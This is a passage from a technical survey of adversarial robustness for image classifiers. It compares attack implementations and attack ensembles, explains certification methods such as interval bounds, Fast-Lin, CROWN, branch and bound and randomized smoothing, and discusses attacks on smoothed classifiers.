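| DDN, best version | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 1 |
| Adversarial Library | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 15 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 | 17 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 18 |
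| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 26 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 27 |

The three best Carlini–Wagner implementations came close to DDN on the ordinary network and the one trained with augmented adversarial training, but all five did much worse than DDN on the network trained for certification. Rony, Granger and colleagues had found the same weakness on a network of this kind.

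These ranks apply only to a shortened version of the attack, because Cinà and colleagues cut the whole search, including the search for c, to fit into 2,000 passes. When Rony, Granger and colleagues allowed more passes, the attack's CIFAR-10 distances were close to the best. The attack is therefore a poor choice when passes are limited, but the ranks don't show how it would do with its usual settings.

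The two L-infinity implementations did worse. Both ranked near the bottom among L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, where the weaker one scored 62.5% and the best attack scored 97.6%. On the network trained to resist unseen attacks, the Adversarial Library version found an adversarial example for every image but scored only 0.6% because its perturbations were so large.

All five rows of the L2 table represent the same attack, so much of the spread comes from differences in implementation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes extra backward passes. As a result, it completed only about 480 forward passes per image before its budget ran out. The TorchAttacks version stopped itself early, after about 200 steps on the ordinary network.

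Other attacks varied just as much between libraries. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26% because it used five random starts per radius instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller radii. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. In one library, DeepFool could crash on certain labels, and in another, the L0 version of FMN crashed when projecting the perturbation. A researcher who uses a single library's version of an attack may therefore overestimate a network's robustness because of a software fault or an unsuitable default setting.

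### Combining attacks within a fixed budget

No implementation scored 100% overall, and the best attack varied by network. ALMA, which adjusts its penalty weight at every step, ranked first among L2 attacks with 98.4% on the network with augmented adversarial training, but it scored 37.6% on the network that masks gradients. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each image is therefore safer than relying on one.

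In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues selected combinations of minimum-norm attacks using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. They allowed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, and each larger combination extended the smaller one. The average optimality scores on the two sets of networks differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the combinations had not overfitted to the first 17.

AutoAttack tests only one radius at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten radii per network and interpolated between them to estimate its robustness curve. In L2, their combination with 4,000 passes scored at least as high as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 new networks. In L-infinity, it did so on 9 networks with 4,000 passes and on 10 with 12,000. In L1, it did so on 8 networks with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

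These scores cover the whole curve, whereas benchmarks normally use a single radius. At that radius, the L2 combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and with 12,000 passes they reduced robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network at an L2 radius of 3.0, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the combination reduced it to 15.5%. Nearly a quarter of the images that AutoAttack had failed to break were therefore not robust. In L-infinity, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks, although the average difference was 0.2 points. AutoAttack remains a strong choice for an L-infinity test at one radius, but it is less dependable in L2.

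### Rankings at a single radius

Two networks' robustness curves can cross, so accuracy at a single radius may not show which network is more robust overall. This happened with two of the CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparison of norms. At an L2 radius of 0.5, Wang's network kept about 70% accuracy and Maini's about 59%, but at larger radii Maini's was more accurate.

Scionis and colleagues therefore rank networks by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network whose attack distance for each image is the longest found on any tested network. In L2, Maini's network scored 60.4% and Wang's 59.5%, so Wang's 11-point lead at the usual radius became a slight deficit over the full range. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's L-infinity ranking as the radius changed.

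The radius is still relevant because the area gives weight to distances far beyond the usual budget, which may not interest someone who needs protection only against very small changes. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise users to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their application.

### The pool's best distance is still an upper bound

The smallest distance found by a pool of attacks is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. Adding another attack can lower this bound but can't prove that it equals the minimum. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool found a closer example for any image, and the score can fall if someone adds a better attack.

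A large pool also gives less assurance if its attacks tend to fail on the same images. Scionis and colleagues combined only white-box, gradient-based attacks, and they warn that such a pool can't properly evaluate defences that mask gradients. Even without masking, several gradient methods may reach the same local minimum.

Upper bounds can't prove which of two networks is more robust. To save computation when comparing a new network with an established one, Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting the new network if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below the established network's curve after 12,000, because further passes can only lower the new network's curve. They apply this to Maini's network in L-infinity and conclude that it is less robust at every radius than the top-ranked network. The conclusion is plausible, but a stronger attack could also lower the established network's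 curve. To prove that the established network is more robust for a particular image and radius, one would need an adversarial example for the new network and a certificate for the established one.

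## Proving that no perturbation in a norm ball changes the label

A certifier works with the same quantity as an attacker, the margin. For an image x with the correct label y and a radius ε, it has to show that

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} M(x+\delta) > 0 .$$

It does this by calculating a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and checking whether that bound is positive.

Attacks and certifiers both replace this problem with an easier one. The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the label condition into a penalty but still runs the real network on a real image, so the size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. A certifier uses a larger set of outputs, which contains everything the network can produce in the ball plus some outputs that no image in the ball produces. The lowest margin in this set is no higher than the true minimum, so any radius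 at which it stays positive is a lower bound on the minimum distortion.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to compare the main methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may be negative, and its margin is

$$M(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1. Under the L-infinity norm, each coordinate can move by up to ε in either direction.

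Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If both are positive, the two ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is positive, its ReLU is at most 2ε and the other is 0. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the minimum distortion is 0.5.

PGD finds this minimum from most starting points. Where x₁ > |x₂|, both ReLUs are on and the attack increases x₁ until it reaches ε. Where exactly one ReLU is on, the attack moves to a corner of the box, where the margin is also at its minimum. In the remaining quarter of the box, both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. With a radius of 0.51 and a few random restarts, PGD would almost certainly find a point such as (0.51, 0), where the margin is −0.02.

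### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the intervals for a layer's inputs have centres m and half-widths r, the interval for a neuron with weights w and bias b has centre w·m + b and half-width Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2ε. The margin is at least 1 − 4ε, which certifies every radius below 0.25, half the true distance.

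The bound is loose because it assumes that both ReLUs can output 2ε at once. z₁ equals 2ε only when x₂ is ε, but z₂ equals 2ε only when x₂ is −ε. Interval propagation does not account for the two neurons sharing an input. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow with every layer.

### Linear bounds

Linear methods keep that record by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced one called Fast-Lin. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is already linear. Otherwise it is unstable, and Fast-Lin places it between two parallel lines:

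$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1) and the lower line is 0.75z.

In the two-input network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both ReLUs, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so the upper lines give its lower bound:

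$$M \;\ge\; 1 - \Big(\frac{z_1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big) - \Big(\frac{z_2}{2} + \varepsilon\Big) = 1 - 2\varepsilon - x_1 \;\ge\; 1 - 3\varepsilon .$$

This certifies every radius below one third. The input x₂ cancels out, which could not happen with intervals.

For a deeper network, Fast-Lin works as follows:

1. Calculate the limits l and u for every neuron in the first layer from the norm ball.
2. For a neuron in the next layer, replace each unstable ReLU that feeds into it with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the connecting weight. Multiply out the layers to get a linear function of the pixels.
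3. Find the lowest value of this function in the ball, which is its value at the original image minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. Calculate the highest value in the same way.
4. Repeat this layer by layer up to the output.
5. Use binary search to find the largest ε for which the lower bound on the margin is positive.

At the last layer, bounding each logit separately can be too loose. Suppose the cat logit is 4 + h and the dog logit is 2.5 + h, where h can be anything between −1 and 1. Separate bounds allow a cat logit of 3 and a dog logit of 3.5, even though the cat logit is always 1.5 higher. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract each wrong class's output weights from the correct class's and bound the difference directly.

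CROWN, a later method, lets the lower line have any slope α from 0 to 1. The line αz never rises above the ReLU, so every choice of α gives a valid bound. A version called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best bound. Optimizing the slopes wouldn't help in the two-input network, where the bound uses only the upper lines.

Linear programming can combine several lines for each ReLU, but it gives the same bound in the example, 1 − 3ε. On the networks where Weng and colleagues could run it, its bounds were usually about 10% tighter than those from their methods, and never more than 35% tighter, but their methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster.

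They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 certificate within a factor of about ln n of the minimum distortion, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. This is a worst-case result, so a fast certificate can still be tight on a particular network.

### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.4, the true minimum of the example's margin is 0.2, so the network is robust. The interval bound is −0.6 and the linear bound is −0.2, so neither method can prove it. A proof is possible if the certifier divides the box according to the signs of z₁ and z₂:

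- If z₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero. The upper line for the second gives M ≥ 0.6 − z₂/2, which is at least 0.2.
- If z₁ is zero or positive, the first ReLU outputs z₁. The bound is then 0.6 − z₁ − z₂/2, which can be as low as −0.2, so this region needs another split.
- If z₁ and z₂ are both zero or positive, the margin is exactly 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2.
- If z₁ is zero or positive and z₂ is negative, the margin is exactly 1 − z₁, which is also at least 0.2.

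The first, third and fourth regions cover the whole box, and the margin is positive in each, so the proof is complete.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes branch and bound, in which a verifier repeatedly picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem on the sign of its input and bounds both parts. Once every ReLU in a region has an input of fixed sign, the verifier can calculate the minimum margin there exactly. The number of regions can double with each further ReLU, so the order of the splits matters. One common rule is to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and another is to test the most promising few before choosing. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining regions is still valid for the whole ball.

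The bounds in each region should also take the sign conditions into account. Suppose that in the region where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a verifier has the linear bound 0.5 − x₁ − x₂. With ε = 0.4, its lowest value in the whole box is −0.3, at (0.4, 0.4), but that point is outside the region. The verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) to the bound for any β ≥ 0, because this term is never positive inside the region and so can't make the bound too high. The result is

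$$0.5 - (1-\beta)(x_1 + x_2).$$

Its minimum over the box is 0.1 for β = 0.5, 0.5 for β = 1, and −0.3 again for β = 2. *Beta-CROWN* applies this idea to every split ReLU. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, like the weight that the ALMA attack adjusts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that the bound is sound for any non-negative β, so a poor search for β can weaken a certificate but cannot make it false.

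Earlier verifiers applied these conditions by solving a linear program in every region. Wang and colleagues instead used gradient steps on a graphics card, which made verification up to 1,000 times faster on a set of CIFAR-10 problems. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines adjustable slopes, multipliers and branch and bound. The verifier can also use mixed-integer programming for small networks.

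A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLU signs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this for control problems, where linear bounds become tight once the pieces of the input region are small enough. In the example at ε = 0.4, a proof by repeatedly halving the box needs five pieces, while one by ReLU splits needs three. The difference is much greater for images, since halving the range of each intensity in a CIFAR-10 image just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

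### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate limits how fast the logits can change. Suppose that moving the input by an L2 distance d never moves the whole list of logits by more than L·d, also measured in L2. The number L is then a Lipschitz constant of the network. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the list, because one logit can fall while the other rises by the same amount. The label therefore can't change at any distance below

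$$r = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

For the cat's margin of 1.5, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 1.06. (A certifier that bounds the margin's rate of change directly, as in the first calculation for the cat, doesn't need the factor √2.)

The simplest way to find a Lipschitz constant is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is at most 1. In the two-input network, the first layer can stretch L2 distances by √2, and the final subtraction can stretch them by another √2. The margin therefore falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, which gives a certificate of 0.5, equal to the minimum L2 distortion. For L-infinity, both factors are 2, so the certificate is only 0.25.

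The L2 result is exact because the example's first layer stretches every direction equally. In a trained network, the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most, so the product of the layers' maximum stretches overestimates the network's. For Weng and colleagues' two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the product gave an average L-infinity certificate of 0.0026, compared with 0.031 for Fast-Lin. With three layers, the averages were 0.00007 and 0.022.

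One remedy is to build the network from layers that preserve L2 distances, as the 2025 paper on block reflector orthogonal layers does. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 by design, and computing the certificate takes one run of the network and a division. However, this method restricts the weights, and it can't certify an existing network with ordinary layers.

Another remedy is to bound the rate of change only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues' second method, Fast-Lip, finds the steepest possible slope for each input separately, letting each unstable ReLU be on or off. In the example, the steepest slopes are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Under L-infinity, they add up to 3, so the certificate is one third, the same as Fast-Lin's. It falls short of 0.5 because the two slopes can't occur together. When both ReLUs are on, the slope for x₁ is 2 but the slope for x₂ is zero. In their experiments,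 Fast-Lip gave larger L1 certificates than Fast-Lin on two-layer networks but was much weaker on deep ones.

### Fast-Lin's certificates and Carlini–Wagner distances

Weng and colleagues judged their certificates against the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner L2 and L-infinity attacks, which they ran for 3,000 iterations. The table gives averages over 100 images with random targets. Each ratio is the average attack distance divided by the average Fast-Lin certificate.

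| Network (layers × neurons) | L-infinity certificate | L-infinity attack | Ratio | L2 certificate | L2 attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0806 | 2.6 | 0.628 | 1.196 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0811 | 3.5 | 0.465 | 1.226 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.1291 | 4.2 | 0.633 | 1.878 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.1484 | 6.7 | 0.439 | 2.039 | 4.6 |
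| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.1303 | 15.8 | 0.189 | 1.892 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 | 0.077 | 0.950 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 | 0.041 | 0.764 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 | 0.059 | 0.973 | 16.4 |

A ratio of 20 could mean that the attack's distance is far too long, that the certificate is far too short, or both. For the two smallest networks, Reluplex computed the exact minimum distortion under L-infinity, which averaged 0.078 and 0.068. The attack's distances were therefore 4% and 19% too high, and the certificates were too low by factors of 2.5 and 3. On the three-layer network, Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image, while Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds.

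Nobody calculated exact distances for the larger networks, but loose certificates probably account for most of the gap there too. As the large MNIST networks grew from two layers to four, the attack's L-infinity distance hardly changed, while the certified distance shrank to about a quarter. A deeper network has more unstable ReLUs, and the error from each one carries over into the bounds for later layers.

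Even a loose certificate can be enough to show that a defence works. Weng and colleagues also certified two defended versions of the three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, one trained adversarially and one with defensive distillation. The average L-infinity certificate after adversarial training was 0.173, which is more than the attack's average distance of 0.148 on the undefended network. If the two averages cover comparable images, adversarial training must have increased the average minimum distortion, whatever better attacks might find later. Distillation raised the average certificate from 0.022 to 0.038, but this doesn't prove any improvement, because the undefended network's true average minimum could be anywhere between 0.022 and 0.148.

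### Attacking before proving

Many verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. If the ball contains an adversarial example, no proof is possible, and branch and bound could divide the ball for hours before reaching a region that contains the example. An attack can often find one in seconds, and a failed attack adds little to the total running time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results that show how much each stage contributes. Competing programs had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stopped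 if none of them settled the question.

| Problems | Total | SuperSimple, counterexamples | SuperSimple, proofs | α,β-CROWN, counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 200 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 127 |
| Networks with certified training | 60 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 27 |

On the two image benchmarks, PGD alone found as many counterexamples as the winning verifier, so nearly all of the verifier's extra work went into proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a graphics card and because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

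PGD doesn't find every counterexample, though, and when it misses one, a faulty verifier might report a false proof that none exists. One of the competition's benchmarks tests for this by including problems whose counterexamples are deliberately hard for PGD to find.

The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 80% of their problems within 100 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex had struggled with networks of fewer than 100 hidden neurons. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 problems on image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but these networks had only five inputs.

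The 60 problems on networks with certified training were harder, and α,β-CROWN settled only 63% of them. This benchmark was designed to be difficult. Of the ten problems for each network, the same verifier had previously taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds on three and more than 1,000 seconds on another three.

### Certified training

The goal of robust training is to minimise the highest loss in the norm ball around each training image. Adversarial training uses the loss at the point an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball.

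Training with interval bounds computes the cross-entropy from the lower bound on the true class's logit and the upper bounds on all the others. Suppose each of the cat photograph's logits, 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, can move by 0.5 in either direction. The worst combination is 3.5, 3.0 and 1.0, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.23 to 0.52. Gradient descent on the weights then lowers this worst-case loss, partly by separating the classes and partly by narrowing the intervals, which makes the network easier to certify.

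*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) describes the "paradox of certified training", in which loose interval bounds often give better results than tighter ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. The tightness of a bound on a fixed network doesn't show how well gradient descent can improve that bound when the weights change.

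One likely obstacle is that some tighter bounds jump during training. A common version of CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the lowest value of the line drops from 0 to −1, although the network has barely changed. The interval method's lower limit stays at 0. Fast-Lin's slopes don't jump, but they depend on the limits from earlier layers, so changing one early weight can alter every later slope, which probably makes the loss harder to minimise.

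The paradox has exceptions. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that tighter bounds trained better networks for L2 balls and for small L-infinity balls, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. COAP did best in these cases. Weng and colleagues point out that it computes its bounds by the same procedure as Fast-Lin. Interval training did worst, perhaps partly because it encloses a layer's possible outputs in a box, and a box fits a high-dimensional L2 ball badly. But De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured accuracy with AutoAttack, not with certificates, so their results don't show which network had the highest certified accuracy.

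They also found that certified training usually did worse than adversarial training, both on unaltered images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher on unaltered images and up to 15 points higher under attack. The exception was MNIST with an L-infinity radius of 0.1, where certified training had a lower error rate under attack.

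De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between COAP and adversarial training to unstable ReLUs, because the bounds are exact for all the others. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, and the gap grew with the radius. The gap was also small when they allowed perturbations along only a few random directions, and it widened as they added directions, which made it more likely that one pointed towards the decision boundary.

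Newer methods combine certified and adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds. The competition's six networks with certified training used this method, and their developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, one network labelled 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 was 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version labelled 85.37% of unaltered images correctly, but its certified accuracy at the same radius was 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the second. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier's results don't show which network is more robust.

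## Randomized smoothing and attacks on smoothed classifiers

The verifiers described so far compute bounds layer by layer, and as networks grow, the bounds get looser or the running times get longer. Randomized smoothing instead builds a new classifier from a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, and it can certify this classifier without any knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest L2 radius that can be guaranteed from these predictions and used it to certify classifiers for full-resolution ImageNet photographs. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked at that scale.

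### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the original network the base network, f. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every intensity and returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28. If an attacker moves the image by 0.25, the distribution of noisy copies moves by the same amount and still overlaps the original distribution by 80%, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 20 percentage points, whatever the base network is.

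The exact radius comes from a sharper version of this argument. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of g stays the same at every L2 distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

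The proof looks for the base network that would lose the most votes. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker moves the image a distance d in some direction. The inputs that f labels "cat" could form any region that contains 99% of the cloud. The vote for "cat" falls furthest if this region consists of the points that become rarest when the cloud moves, and those are the points furthest back along the attacker's direction. The worst base network is therefore a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the move. Along this one direction the noise is an ordinary Gaussian, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original image. After the move, the share of votes for "cat" is

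$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big).$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two shares are equal when d = R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16. In the worst case, the vote for "cat" drops from 99% to 91% at distance 0.5, to 63% at distance 1 and to 50% at 1.16.

The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed with a second proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. If each vote share p is replaced by the score Φ⁻¹(p), no score changes by more than 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The margin between the top two scores can therefore fall by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the margin by this rate gives R.

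R is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can certify, because the base network could be the linear classifier in the proof, whose smoothed version fails just beyond R. A real network is rarely this worst case, so its smoothed version may be robust far beyond R.

The base network has to classify very noisy images, which ordinary networks aren't trained on, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3.0.

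### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A that has at most a probability α = 0.001 of being too high.
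4. If the bound is above one half, use 1 minus the bound for p_B, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label chosen for its high count in one sample tends to have an inflated count there. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A is safe but can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. With σ = 0.5 and true shares of 60% and 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

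For any image, this procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Deterministic certificates don't have this risk. In practice, the risk hardly affects certified accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues corrected for it on 500 ImageNet images, the certified accuracy curve barely changed.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies vote for "cat". If the true p_A were 0.99993, a unanimous vote would still have a probability of 0.99993 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.001. The confidence bound therefore can't be higher than α^(1/n), here about 0.99993, and the radius can't exceed

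$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/100{,}000}\big) \approx 3.8\,\sigma .$$

With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, or 3.8σ, even if the base network labels every possible input "cat". Taking a hundred times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 4.8σ, and taking just 1,000 would lower it to about 2.5σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than R. The certificate guarantees that the true label keeps the most votes in an infinite sample, but the perturbation may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains when using a finite sample.

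### Why an attack on the base network misses the target

The Carlini–Wagner attack can find an adversarial example for the base network at distance 0.3 even if the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.16 for the same image. The base network mislabels that one point but still labels most noisy copies of it correctly. The distance of 0.3 is therefore not an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's minimum distortion. A failed attack on the base network doesn't show that the smoothed classifier is robust either, since the network may label everything close to the image correctly and still be almost evenly split on noisy copies of it.

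An attacker has to lower the vote count. Like a single label, the count changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Attackers therefore average the network's softmax probabilities over the noisy copies and differentiate the average. Each gradient requires as many network runs as there are copies. In tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, the full Carlini–Wagner search took about 36,000 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image. With 100 noisy copies per gradient, the same search would take about 3.6 million network runs.

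### Attacking the average

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certified radius was by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They ran 20 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. For images with a certified radius R, the attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R in 17% of cases and within 2R in 53%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack maximised the wrong quantity, the average cross-entropy of the noisy copies, so it may have missed closer examples.

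Salman and colleagues take the average first and the logarithm second. Their attack, SmoothAdv, maximises

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(x+\delta+\eta_i)_y\Big)$$

inside an L2 ball, where F gives the softmax probabilities and m is the number of noisy copies. The order matters. Suppose there are two classes and four noisy copies, and an attacker can reach two points. At the first, the true class has a probability of 0.99 on three copies and 0.0001 on the fourth. At the second, it has a probability of 0.4 on all four. The average cross-entropy is 2.31 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so Cohen's objective favours the first, where the true class still wins by three votes to one. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.30 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, where the true class loses every vote.

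The gradients differ in the same way. SmoothAdv's gradient averages the copies' cross-entropy gradients, weighting each copy in proportion to its true-class probability. A copy that the network already mislabels with near certainty gets almost no weight, so the attack concentrates on copies the network still labels correctly.

Salman and colleagues ran 20 steps of this attack on Cohen's CIFAR-10 classifiers. With one noisy copy per step, it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. It improved as they added copies, up to about 128 per step, or 2,560 gradient computations per image. They also tried an estimator that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies each noise vector by the true-class probability it produces and averages the results, so it works even if the network returns only labels. This attack was weak in practice, probably because the estimates varied too much.

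Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv mainly for training. When they trained base networks on its adversarial examples, with noise added, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. These gains don't depend on the strength of the attack, because the certificates come from Cohen's sampling procedure. On CIFAR-10, the new certified accuracies were higher than the accuracy of Cohen's classifiers under attack, so the new classifiers were more robust, barring a small chance of sampling error.

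Smoothing also compared well with deterministic methods. With its certificates converted to L-infinity, Salman and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at a radius of 2/255, compared with 66.04% for the better of the two MTL-IBP networks certified by α,β-CROWN. But they chose this model from all those in their study, some of which used extra training data, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

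### Using certificates to guide an attack

A certificate shows where adversarial examples can't be, and an attacker can use this to skip useless steps. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea. It computes a certified radius at every point it visits and works in two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, move in the direction that reduces the gap between the top two vote shares. Make the step slightly longer than necessary to leave all the certified balls around earlier points, since these can't contain an adversarial example.
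2. Once the label is wrong, move straight back towards the original image, but stay inside the certified balls around the adversarial examples found so far. Every point in those balls has the same wrong label, so the perturbation shrinks without any risk of losing it.

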